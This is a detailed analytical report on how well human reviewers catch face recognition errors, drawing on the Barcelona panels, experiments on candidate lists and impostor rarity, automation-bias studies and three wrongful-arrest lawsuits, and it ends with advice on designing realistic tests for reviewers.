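| All errors | 231 | 269 | 137 | 363 | about 77 to 104 (21% to 29%) |

The panels caught about 95% of the false matches but did much worse on match pairs, wrongly answering "different" on about 30% of the 327 they saw, or about 98 pairs. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues do not report how many of those mistakes fell on the networks' errors, but their other figures give a range. If all 98 fell on the 237 false non-matches, the panels missed 41% of those non-matches. If the panels did equally badly on the match pairs that the networks got right, they missed 30%. The true figure should lie between the two, because the researchers report that human mistakes on match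 pairs were concentrated where the networks had also failed. The panels therefore caught between 59% and 70% of the false non-matches.

A catch rate of 59% could still be useful if the panels were rarely wrong on pairs the networks had judged correctly. If the panels' verdicts had replaced the networks' on every match pair, they would have corrected roughly 140 to 165 false non-matches. But each of the 180 correctly judged pairs stands for about 28 in the full set, so wrongly rejecting just six of the 90 sampled match pairs (under 7%) would have added about 168 errors, more than the panels removed. The passport officers and students in the second Sydney test wrongly rejected 29% of match pairs, so using the panels' verdicts on match pairs would probably have lowered accuracy.

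On mismatch pairs, the sample suggests that panel review would remove more errors than it added. The panels corrected 120 of the 126 false matches and made no mistakes on the 90 sampled pairs that the networks had correctly rejected. Even if the panels' true error rate on such pairs were 4%, the highest that this sample reasonably allows, they would add only about 100 errors across the full set. However, this result depends on pooling the errors of two networks. IR50 alone made only 71 false matches, too few for a sample of 90 to show that review would help.

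In real use, nobody knows in advance which pairs show the same person, so an agency that used the panels for their skill at rejecting false matches would also get their tendency to reject genuine people.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues repeat the main results in a workshop version published in December 2025. That version defines a machine error as a wrong joint answer, based on the average of the two networks' scores, but it still counts 363 errors. The averaged score would have been right on some of the 226 pairs where only one network failed, so the true number of joint errors must be between 137 and 363. The catch rates above therefore describe errors pooled from two networks, and an agency that used either network, or the average of both, would face a different set of errors.

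### People compared with a second network

An agency could use a second model instead of a person to check the first. In the table, both networks were wrong on 137 of the 5,460 pairs, twelve times the roughly 11 expected if their errors were independent (231 × 269 / 5,460). LightCNN repeated 65% of IR50's false non-matches and 46% of its false matches. The panels made far fewer of the same errors, even though they were not especially accurate on match pairs overall.

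Both networks had the same training data, the MS-Celeb-1M photo collection, which probably increased the overlap in their errors. Models from different companies might be better checks on each other, but products sold under different company names won't necessarily be.

These counts also show why it matters which kappa a study reports. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues give a kappa of 0.92 between the two networks, which measures how often they agreed on whether a pair was "same" or "different". Any two accurate judges will agree on most pairs. Error consistency, the version of kappa that compares which pairs each judge got wrong, is about 0.53 on the same counts.

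Pairs that both networks got wrong were also harder for people. On false non-matches, the panels were clearly more likely to be wrong when both networks had failed than when only one had, whichever network it was. The evidence is weaker for false matches. People's answers on the shared errors differed significantly from their answers on errors only IR50 made, but not from those on errors only LightCNN made. Most of the difference was in confidence, with people choosing "Probably not", which is still correct, instead of "No".

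The paper's statistical tests compare the whole spread of answers, so they can detect a loss of confidence even where accuracy hardly changes. It is well established that people are less confident about the networks' false matches than about other mismatch pairs, but the evidence that they are also less accurate is weaker because it consists of only six mistakes. The panels made all six on the 126 false matches and none on the 90 other mismatch pairs. If six mistakes fell at random among these 216 pairs, all six would land on false matches about 4% of the time.

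### Why a single reviewer may do worse

Panels of three achieved the 95% catch rate, but most checkpoints have one officer. Averaging the panel's judgments removes mistakes that only one person makes. If three people each miss 13% of false matches independently, a majority of them will miss a false match a little under 5% of the time. If all three tend to miss the same ones, each person's miss rate could be close to 5%. The panel result is therefore compatible with a single reviewer who misses anywhere from 5% to 13%, and the upper end is nearer to what researchers find when they test people individually.

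One group of 108 annotators judged the pairs the networks got wrong, and a different group of 54 judged pairs the networks got right. About two-thirds of the pairs in the first set were match pairs, compared with half in the second. Some of the difference in results between the two sets could therefore come from the annotators or the mix of pairs, although each annotator judged only ten pairs and so had little time to adapt to the mix.

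The choice of mismatched pairs probably helped the panels too. Some of the false matches paired faces that looked different in sex or ethnicity, and people rejected these more confidently than false matches between faces that looked alike in both respects. An impostor with a borrowed passport will normally choose one from someone of the same sex and similar appearance, so the easy cases should be less common at a border than in this test.

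Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also used the annotators' answers to simulate a review that starts with the pairs on which the networks had the lowest confidence. The annotators never saw the networks' decisions, so the simulation assumes that seeing them would not have changed the annotators' answers.

### Reviewers and faces of different ethnicity

People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues looked for it by calculating error rates for pairs whose two faces had the same ethnic label.

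| Who judged | Errors on White pairs | Errors on Black pairs | Errors on Asian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White annotators | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Black annotators | 55% | 4% | 2% |
| Asian annotators | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| The networks | 9% | 7% | 9% |

White annotators fit the expected pattern. Black annotators did very badly on White pairs, but they did slightly better on Asian pairs than on Black ones. Asian annotators did better on Black pairs than on Asian ones. The "Asian" group may have combined people of South Asian and East Asian origin, who may not be equally familiar with the faces in the test.

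The size of these differences is hard to trust. Each group had about 54 annotators, who judged ten pairs each. An error rate of 55% is worse than guessing, which is odd for people who were otherwise fairly accurate. The weighting may explain it. At least one network failed on two-thirds of the pairs the annotators saw, so the networks' error rates of 7% to 9% must refer to the full set of 5,460 pairs. If the researchers scaled up the human results in the same way, one wrong answer on a sampled pair counts about 28 times as much as one on a pair that a network got wrong. A few careless annotators could then produce a very high error rate.

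The networks made errors at similar rates on all three groups, although 76% of the people in their training set were White. But the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) describes a study in which other models were less accurate on races that were rare in their training data. The study, of about 4,000 people, also found that the viewer's race and the race of the face both affected human accuracy.

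When the model and the reviewer are both less accurate on the same group, a good average catch rate can hide a poor one for that group. Suppose a model errs on 1% of pairs from one group of travellers and 3% from another group of the same size, a reviewer errs on 10% and 30%, and their errors are independent within each group. The reviewer catches 90% of the model's errors in the first group and 70% in the second. The average is 75%, because three-quarters of the model's errors are in the second group. After review, the second group has nine times as many uncorrected errors as the first. An agency should therefore report the catch rate for each group, with enough errors in each to make the figure meaningful.

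### Errors that people would hardly ever make

Some machine errors look absurd to a person, such as an image classifier labelling a Chihuahua as an Abyssinian cat. Estévez Almenzar (2025), who gives this example in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, calls them non-human errors and considers them risky because they are unexpected and hard to predict. They are also the errors best suited to human review, because a reviewer who looks at the picture will usually know the right answer at once.

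In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020), Hancock, Somai and Mileva tested six commercial face recognition systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, in the summer of 2019. Using software that blends faces, they computed the difference in shape and colour between an average male face and an average female one. They added this difference to photographs of real people to make men look like women and women look like men. They altered faces to look Black in the same way. They then had each system compare the altered photograph with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person.

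Five of the six systems still matched at least 88% of the faces altered to look like the other sex. The sixth matched between 30% and 43%. Match rates for faces altered to change their apparent race varied more, from 0% to 76%. The most accurate system on ordinary photographs, with six errors on 700 pairs, was also among the most likely to match altered faces.

Whether these matches were errors is debatable, since each pair came from the same person. Hancock and colleagues accept this and call the matches surprising instead of wrong. They also did not show the altered pairs to people, relying instead on earlier research in which changing a face's apparent sex made viewers see a different person. The experiment is still good evidence that these systems gave much less weight than people do to features that mark sex and race. But it is seven years old, and the systems now on sale may behave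 differently.

People can use information that a model may ignore, such as the scars, marks and tattoos that Edakoth and colleagues mention. A scar visible on only one face might help a person correctly judge a pair that the similarity score gets wrong, although the same person could have acquired the scar between photos.

### Agreement about which pairs are hard

Hancock and colleagues tested whether people and machines compare faces in unrelated ways, as the altered faces might suggest. If so, each would be good at catching the other's mistakes. The team used four matching tests that researchers had built to be difficult for people. One used photographs of male models whose appearance changed between shoots, and another showed women with and without heavy make-up. For each pair, the team compared the six systems' similarity scores with the share of people who had answered correctly.

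Human and machine rankings of the pairs by difficulty were correlated, at 0.41 for match pairs and 0.27 for mismatch pairs. The six systems' rankings were much more closely correlated with one another, at 0.72 and 0.57. Every human–machine correlation for match pairs was higher than every one for mismatch pairs, so the pairs that people and machines found difficult overlapped more when the photographs showed one person than when they showed two strangers. This fits the Barcelona results, where people caught nearly all the networks' false matches but missed many more of their false non-matches.

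Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found a similar relationship with a newer network. They used the unaided answers of 383 people from their experiments on human–machine teams. The correlation between the network's similarity score and human accuracy was 0.56 for match pairs and −0.27 for mismatch pairs. Both correlations indicate that people and the network tended to find the same pairs hard, because a high score is closer to the right answer on a match pair but closer to a false match on a mismatch pair. The earlier study reported its mismatch correlation as positive, but the relationship is the same.

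Similarity ratings avoid the change of sign because the human and system scales run in the same direction. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, people rated pairs from 0 to 100, and their ratings correlated with a system's scores at 0.54 for match pairs and 0.43 for mismatch pairs.

A correlation of 0.41 can noticeably reduce the share of a machine's errors that a reviewer catches. This example assumes that people get 25% of match pairs wrong on average, that this rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that difficulty roughly follows a bell curve for both people and the machine. The 2% of pairs that are hardest for the machine lie, on average, 2.4 standard deviations above its mean difficulty. For people, the same pairs lie 0.41 × 2.4, or about one standard deviation, above the mean,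 so people would get about 40% of them wrong. With a correlation of 0.27, they would get about 35% wrong. People would therefore still catch most of the errors, but the catch rate would fall from 75% to between 60% and 65%. If the reviewer were another machine with the same average accuracy and spread as people, a correlation of 0.72 would lower its catch rate to about 49%.

This is only a rough guide, because a correlation calculated over all pairs need not hold for the few that a model gets wrong. The network in Carragher and Hancock got all 168 pairs right, so those data contain no machine errors for people to catch. Some pairs were exceptions to the general pattern, though. The network's score was close to its threshold on some pairs that over 90% of people got right, and well on the correct side on others that most people got wrong. If the network had failed on pairs of the first kind,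 human review would have looked very effective.

### Results with newer models

Knoche and Rigoll (2023) used much the same design with several leading models of the time. They asked 60 people to judge cases that the models could not classify correctly, and found that combining human and machine decisions improved accuracy on several standard tests. But an agency buying software in 2026 will want to know about the errors of current commercial models, which make far fewer errors than IR50 and LightCNN.

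Edakoth and colleagues provide the best recent evidence. Their volunteers missed 21% of the highest-scoring false matches, four times the miss rate of the panels in Barcelona. Several differences could explain the gap. The volunteers judged alone, the models were better, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring mismatched pairs they could find in each band.

The results also varied between the four commercial models, despite their similar accuracy. In the highest score band, the published sensitivity and bias figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the models, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this variation when choosing a model. A model that makes more false matches could be the better choice if reviewers catch a larger share of them. For example, if one model makes 20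 false matches in 10,000 comparisons and reviewers miss 29% of them, about 5.8 remain. If another makes 30 and reviewers miss 17%, about 5.1 remain.

The suggestion is sensible, but these figures are too uncertain to base a product choice on. Volunteers saw only three false matches per model in that band, and three of the pairs appeared in two models' sets. One unusually convincing pair of look-alikes could account for much of the difference.

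In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), people and models broadly agreed about which faces were similar. According to the University of Notre Dame's description of the study, people who were naturally good at recognising faces agreed with the models at least 15% more often than others did.

This could be a problem for agencies that select skilled reviewers. If the best reviewers judge faces more as the models do, they might also share more of the models' mistakes. The result does not show that they do, because a skilled person and an accurate model will agree more often simply by both being right more often. To find out whether their errors overlap more, researchers would have to compare the catch rates of strong and weak reviewers on the pairs the model gets wrong. Skilled reviewers could easily have the higher catch rate even if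 their remaining errors are more like the model's.

### How errors can differ in kind and still overlap

The 126 false matches from Barcelona support both the claim that machines make mistakes people would not make and the claim that people and machines struggle with the same faces. Some matches paired people who looked different in sex or ethnicity, and annotators confidently rejected these. Others paired people who looked alike, and annotators were less sure. A researcher could find support for either claim by picking out only one group. An agency needs to know what proportion of its model's errors belongs to each group, and that proportion can change when the model does.

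Hancock and colleagues mention that a developer could add a rule rejecting any pair of faces that differ in apparent sex or race, though they leave open whether that would be desirable. Suppose a model makes 100 false matches, 40 between people who differ in apparent sex or race and 60 between look-alikes. If reviewers miss 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, they miss about 12 of the 100. The rule would remove the first group, cutting the model's false matches by 40%, but reviewers would still miss 12 of the remaining 60. Their miss rate would rise from about 12% to 20%, and almost as many impostors would get through as before.

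## Testing on look-alikes from searches and on rare impostors

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on which errors the tester collects, and it falls as more of those errors are look-alikes. The Barcelona panels that missed 6 of 126 false matches judged errors from a collection of 600 people. A police search compares one face with millions, so its false matches are harder to spot.

### Why larger databases return closer look-alikes

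If the person police want is not in the database, the top candidate is the stranger the model scores as most similar. That stranger will be a closer match in a larger database.

The table gives the similarity score that, on average, one stranger in the database will exceed if strangers' scores follow a bell curve. Scores are in standard deviations above the strangers' mean.

| Faces searched | Standard deviations above the average stranger |
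|---|---|
| 17 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 |

The first row matches the Sydney passport test, where the experimenters chose each impostor from 17 students. The problem is probably worse in real databases than the table suggests, because they also contain people's siblings, including twins.

People judge resemblance somewhat differently from a model, so the model's best candidate will usually look less remarkable to them. But the two kinds of judgment are correlated, and a list gives the reviewer several chances to be fooled. If the correlation on mismatch pairs is 0.4, the most convincing of the eight closest faces in a million will look so much like the target to a person that only about one random stranger in 1,000 would look as similar. If the correlation is 0.27, about one in 200 would. Both are much closer likenesses than the best of 17.

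### How well people review candidate lists

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of people on lists of this kind, made with real passport photographs and commercial software that the Australian passport office was using to find people applying under a second name. For each applicant, the software returned the eight most similar faces from more than a million. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with a photograph from the applicant's own previous application, typically taken six to ten years earlier. They shuffled the faces and asked participants whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, which face was theirs.

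In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit got 45% of the lists right for adults and 39% for children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and included passport staff.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

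Someone who answered "not here" to every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, and would never have found a fraud.

The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched. The study cannot show what made the examiners better, because there were only seven of them and they had both more training and more practice. Natural ability may also have contributed. Length of service again made no difference, and individual staff scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

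Old photographs explain some of the errors, but only on lists that included the applicant. People also did badly on lists of only strangers, which White and colleagues attribute to the software's ability to find look-alikes in a huge database. A second result fits this explanation. Participants were more accurate on non-Caucasian applicants (52%) than on Caucasian ones (48%), the reverse of what the researchers expected. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more Caucasian faces to search for a convincing look-alike. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and they offer the larger pool of faces only as a possible explanation.

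Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with lists of 100 faces, both experienced reviewers and beginners picked more wrong faces, found the right one less often, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had not found the face after searching began to guess. The investigators in South Wales were looking through 200 faces, twice as many.

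### What better models have changed

The software in the 2015 study put the right face among its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. Leading models now do far better on databases several times that size. If the wanted person is in the database and the photograph is good, the right face will nearly always come first, with a score well above any stranger's. An agency can then set a threshold and show the reviewer only the top face if its score is high enough, or no face if it isn't. White and colleagues' estimate that human error halved the accuracy of the whole system is therefore out of date for such searches.

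It is less out of date for blurred security camera frames and for people who are not in the database. Investigators who search without a threshold will still get a list of strangers, and a better model does not make those strangers easier to tell from the target. Reviewers have not improved along with the models. The volunteers in the Edakoth experiment missed about a fifth of the highest-scoring false matches from commercial models.

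### Three wrongful arrests

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the case based on her lawsuit. An investigator in West Fargo ran the picture from a fake identity card the thief had used through face recognition software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. According to KQ2, West Fargo police used Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs from the internet.

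Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card, so someone still had to compare Lipps with the woman in the security footage. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* describes court documents in which a detective in neighbouring Fargo wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps's lawyers say her build, features and tattoos all differed from the suspect's. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before the arrest. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

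Fargo police at first defended their safeguards, but their chief apologised a week later (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). The city is still contesting the lawsuit and has asked a federal judge to dismiss it, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

More people took part in the case of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had searched with grainy surveillance images, and the software reported what Dillon's lawsuit calls "a 93% match". A restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a police lineup. But CBS News reports that, according to the lawsuit, this employee had not seen the suspect's encounter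 with the child, and police never showed the child any photographs. *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, a statement from the ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, adds that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", which pointed away from Dillon, and that police did not tell the court.

When officers came to arrest him, Dillon argued for 20 minutes that they had the wrong man. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), Dillon recalls one officer answering that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the software, told ABC News that its results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. It blames an officer for not doing so in Dillon's case.

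In the third case, hardly anyone checked the match, according to the lawsuit. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied on the face recognition result alone, although department policy treats such results only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

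No court has yet decided the facts in these three suits, so the details come largely from the plaintiffs. In each case, the evidence that cleared the suspect was unrelated to the face. Bank records, an alibi or a home five hours' drive away could have exposed the error before the arrest, but looking at the photographs again was not a reliable way to find it.

### Why a witness is not an independent check

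The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the lineup tested the same resemblance again, so the restaurant employee's pick was not independent confirmation of the software's result. The ACLU of Florida makes this point about lineups that mix one look-alike with randomly chosen "fillers", people police know to be innocent.

Suppose police think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before a lineup, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness might pick that person 15% of the time. A pick would then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 84%. If software found the suspect by appearance, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time, and a pick would raise the probability of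 guilt only to 57%.

Choosing fillers who also resemble the culprit would help, but software may not choose them well. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that lineups with fillers chosen by software could be unfair, because a model's similarity scores agree only moderately with people's. A filler with a high score may not look like the culprit to a witness.

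Two people can also make the same mistake without software. Police arrested Steve Talley after a series of bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife had identified him in security footage, and an FBI facial examiner later agreed with her, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*. Both were wrong, even though she knew his face well and the examiner was a trained specialist.

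### What wrongful arrests cannot show

When a reviewer rejects a false match, nobody makes an arrest, so reporters and lawyers rarely learn of the case. CBS News counts more than a dozen publicly known false arrests involving face recognition. We can't calculate the reviewers' catch rate from that count without knowing how many false matches they saw. If police reviewers had acted on 12 false matches, their catch rate would be 50% if they had seen 24 and 99.9% if they had seen 12,000.

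The count is also too low, by an unknown amount. Lipps, Dillon and Osorio could all show that they had been somewhere else. A person with no alibi who lives near the crime might never prove the match wrong. To calculate a catch rate, a police force would have to record every candidate its reviewers accepted or rejected, and find out later which decisions were right. Even without a catch rate, the arrests show that a written policy does not ensure that anyone looks for independent evidence, and that several people can approve the same wrong face.

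### When impostors are rare

In most experiments, half of the face pairs are mismatches, but impostors are much rarer in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. A reviewer who checks a model's decisions may see false matches even less often. If one traveller in 400 is an impostor and the model stops 99% of impostors, only about one in 40,000 of the travellers it accepts is an impostor.

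Papesh and Goldinger (2014) tested whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. According to Medical Xpress (2014), volunteers each judged more than 200 pairs, comparing recent photographs with student identity photographs up to seven years older. Mueller and colleagues report that the volunteers missed about a quarter of the mismatches when 50% of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when 10% were. Medical Xpress gives the first figure as about 20%.

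Rarity could have this effect in two ways. People might look less carefully and become worse at telling faces apart, which would lower their sensitivity. Or they might tell them apart just as well but demand stronger evidence before answering "different".

A change in leaning can greatly increase the number of missed impostors while improving overall accuracy. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and no leaning gets 16% of match pairs and 16% of mismatch pairs wrong. On 1,000 pairs with 100 mismatches, this reviewer misses 16 impostors and rejects 143 genuine people. If the same reviewer leans towards "same" by half a standard deviation, they miss 31 impostors and reject 60 genuine people, so total errors fall from 159 to 91.

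### Two experiments with a model's answers on screen

Mueller and colleagues' test set was closer to real conditions than most. Its 160 pairs of male faces reflected the ethnic mix of London, and only 16 were mismatches. The similarity scores came from a real research model, which made no errors on the set. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the model had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. They judged each pair first without help and then with the model's answer.

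One group of 54 people saw the model's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The model's help improved sensitivity by about the same amount in both groups. The model was always right, so anyone could have reached 100% by copying it, but everyone wrongly overrode it at least once. People's stated trust in AI did not predict how much they gained from its help, but those who were better at matching faces without help made better use of the model's answers.

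People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "same" than people who saw the scores. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, and was present even in the judgments they made before seeing the model's answer. They also gained as much confidence on pairs that were difficult for the model as on easy ones, whereas people who saw the scores changed their minds less when the score was near the threshold. A third group of 111 people, who had no help from a model, was also more inclined to answer "same" than the group with scores. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers the score.

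This experiment cannot give a catch rate because the model made no errors. It also had no condition with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so it does not show how much the rarity of mismatches contributed.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the share of mismatched pairs in the second of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*. Seventy-eight people each judged three blocks of 40 face pairs with a model's answer on screen. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the blocks. The participants did not know these proportions and were never told whether their answers were right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but they leaned clearly towards answering "same" in the two blocks with few mismatches.

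Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people detect rare impostors. The model made three errors in each block of 40 pairs, so it scored 92.5%. A person who answered "same" to every pair in the 5% block would have scored higher than the model, at 95%, while missing every impostor.

Kokje and colleagues also analysed mismatch pairs separately, but the 10% block had only four of them and the 5% block only two. The model was wrong on one mismatch pair in each block. The odds of a correct answer on mismatch pairs, relative to match pairs, were about a quarter as high in the 10% block as in the balanced block, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.02, which just includes no effect. In the 5% block, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with an interval from 0.25 to over 8. These results are compatible with a large effect of rarity and with none. The experiment gives good evidence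 that rarity changes which answer people lean towards, but little evidence of how many more impostors they miss.

Testing more people would not have solved this problem, because everyone saw the same few pairs and each block used different ones. In a pilot of Mueller and colleagues' test, the share of people who judged a pair correctly had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across pairs. If mismatch pairs vary that much, an average over 20 of them has a margin of error of about 7 points from the choice of pairs alone. The margin is about 16 points for four pairs and about 22 for two.

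### How feedback may make rare mismatches harder to catch

Papesh and Goldinger told participants when they had made a mistake, and Kokje and colleagues point to this as a difference between the studies. Two earlier experiments without feedback also found no loss of accuracy. In one of them, mismatches made up as little as 2% of the pairs.

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested feedback directly. In their first experiment, 91 students judged pairs of photographs taken on the same day, with mismatches making up 80%, 50% or 20% of the pairs. After each mistake the students had to wait a few seconds, and longer if they had missed a mismatch. As mismatches became rarer, the students missed more of them and wrongly rejected fewer matches, while their sensitivity stayed the same. Later experiments used photographs taken months or years apart and varied the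 feedback. Both feedback and larger changes in appearance strengthened the effect of rarity, and they affected participants' sensitivity as well as their leaning toward one answer.

This is awkward for agencies, because feedback is an obvious way to train reviewers and has improved face matching in some other studies. One explanation is that feedback teaches people how rare mismatches are. If 90% of pairs match, someone who often answers "different" will keep hearing they were wrong.

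Feedback at work is probably even more one-sided. A genuine traveller whom an officer stops can produce other documents, so the officer learns of the mistake. An officer who lets an impostor through is unlikely to find out. Over the years, an officer could learn to answer "same" more readily without knowing that this lets more impostors through.

### Building a realistic test set

An agency can produce realistic false matches with its own model and database. It chooses people whose identity it knows for certain, temporarily removes their records and searches for them with photographs of the quality its staff normally receive. Every face the search returns is then a false candidate. If the agency restores the records and searches again, it also learns how often reviewers find the right person. Reviewers should see the same list length, order, scores and threshold as they do at work, and no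 reviewer should see the same target twice.

The test should include many candidate lists that don't contain the wanted person, because such lists can lead police to someone like Lipps. It should also include the kinds of impostors an agency expects, such as people who use a relative's passport. Testing reviewers on photographs of randomly paired strangers would overstate their accuracy.

The rarity of impostors is harder to reproduce because the test needs so many cases. Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 mismatches, which means 24,000 cases if one in 400 is a mismatch. The passport officers in the 2015 study checked about 60 candidate lists a day, so the test would take one officer 400 working days, or twenty officers 20 days. White and colleagues suggest slipping known cases into reviewers' ordinary work, which avoids a separate test and keeps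 reviewers from knowing when they are being tested. The agency would have to intercept those cases before anyone acted on them.

If that is impractical, the agency can run a shorter test at two impostor rates, such as 50% and 5%, and show each pair equally often at both. It should give reviewers only the feedback they would get at work, and report missed impostors separately from rejected genuine people. This would show how much reviewers' tendency to call a pair a match changes as impostors become rarer, but the miss rate measured at 5% could still underestimate the miss rate at a border where one in 400 people is an impostor.

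## Testing reviewers who can see the machine's answer

People who would recognize a false match on their own may accept it once they see the machine's answer. The panels in Barcelona rejected 95% of two networks' false matches, but they might have accepted more of them if they had seen the networks' answers.

Besides falling into automation bias, reviewers can under-use an accurate machine by overruling it too often. In face matching experiments the same people usually do both, so an agency that trains its staff to avoid only one of these errors would leave the other unaddressed.

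### How to set up the test

The tester measures accuracy on comparable pairs of faces for the machine alone, for people alone and for people who can see the machine's answer. If the machine is much more accurate than people, they can raise their scores just by copying it, so an improvement over people alone is almost guaranteed. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) argues that a team should have to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

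People also have to judge the pairs the machine got wrong without seeing its answers. The machine's errors tend to fall on pairs that people find hard, so reviewers may do badly on them whether or not they see its answer. Carragher and Hancock dealt with this by dividing a 168-pair test into two equally difficult halves. Each participant judged one half alone and the other with the system's answers, with the halves swapped for some participants. A control group judged both halves alone, which showed whether people improved with practice.

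From these figures the tester can work out how well an ideal reviewer would do with the machine's help. This reviewer would correct the machine's errors as often as people judging alone get those pairs right, and would accept its answer on all the remaining pairs. Real reviewers fall short by abandoning correct judgments when the machine is wrong and by overriding it when it is right. The tester should count these two kinds of mistake separately because they need different remedies.

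### Experiments with labels

Fysh and Bindemann showed 90 students, 30 in each of three experiments, pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right on 60% of pairs and wrong on 20%. In the first experiment, the students were told to ignore the labels, but they were still eight or nine percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right.

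In the second experiment, the students were told to check the pairs carefully because some labels were wrong. Their accuracy on mismatch pairs was 69% when the label was "unresolved". A wrong "same" label lowered it to 48%, while a correct label raised it only to 70%.

The third experiment was closer to working with a reliable system. Students judged 140 pairs before any wrong labels appeared, and for the first 70 they were told after each answer whether they were right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy was lower on wrongly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones, by 25 points for match pairs and 39 points for mismatch pairs. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch pair at this stage, so the 39-point figure is imprecise. The result is still worrying because the operator of a good passport gate will see far more than 140 correct answers in a row.

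Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, investigated why labels have this effect. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces to rate on a seven-point scale. Some volunteers saw labels they believed came from a computer, some saw labels they believed came from a person, and some saw none. The labels moved ratings by about one step, the distance between "somewhat certain these are different people" and "not sure". The volunteers told matching pairs from mismatched pairs equally well with and without labels, so the labels had changed how much resemblance they required before answering "same", rather than distracting them from the faces. Labels attributed to a person had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers.

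A one-step shift will change a hesitant judgment more easily than a confident one. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that Barragan and colleagues (2022) found that a face recognition system's answers moved people's judgments further when surgical masks covered the faces.

Fysh and Bindemann, and Howard and colleagues, chose which labels would be wrong, so they could show the same pair with a right label to some people and a wrong one to others. Any difference in people's answers therefore had to come from the label. But a real model makes its errors on particular kinds of pairs, and a good one is wrong much less than 20% of the time. So although these experiments are good evidence that people follow labels, they are a poor guide to how often reviewers catch errors at work.

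### Carragher and Hancock's five experiments

Carragher and Hancock based their simulated system on a real network. Because the network got every pair in the test right, they made the simulated system answer a few pairs incorrectly. In the first four experiments, they chose the pairs closest to the network's threshold, where it came nearest to failing. In the fifth, which they call experiment 3, they chose pairs by how well people did on them.

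The researchers recruited adults in the UK online, with 38 to 53 in each group, and told them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. In every experiment except 2b, the participants also knew exactly how accurate the system was.

| Experiment | What people saw | System alone | People alone | People with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | "Same" or "different" | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
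| 1b | The answer and a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a | The answer | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2a | The answer, from a poor system | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
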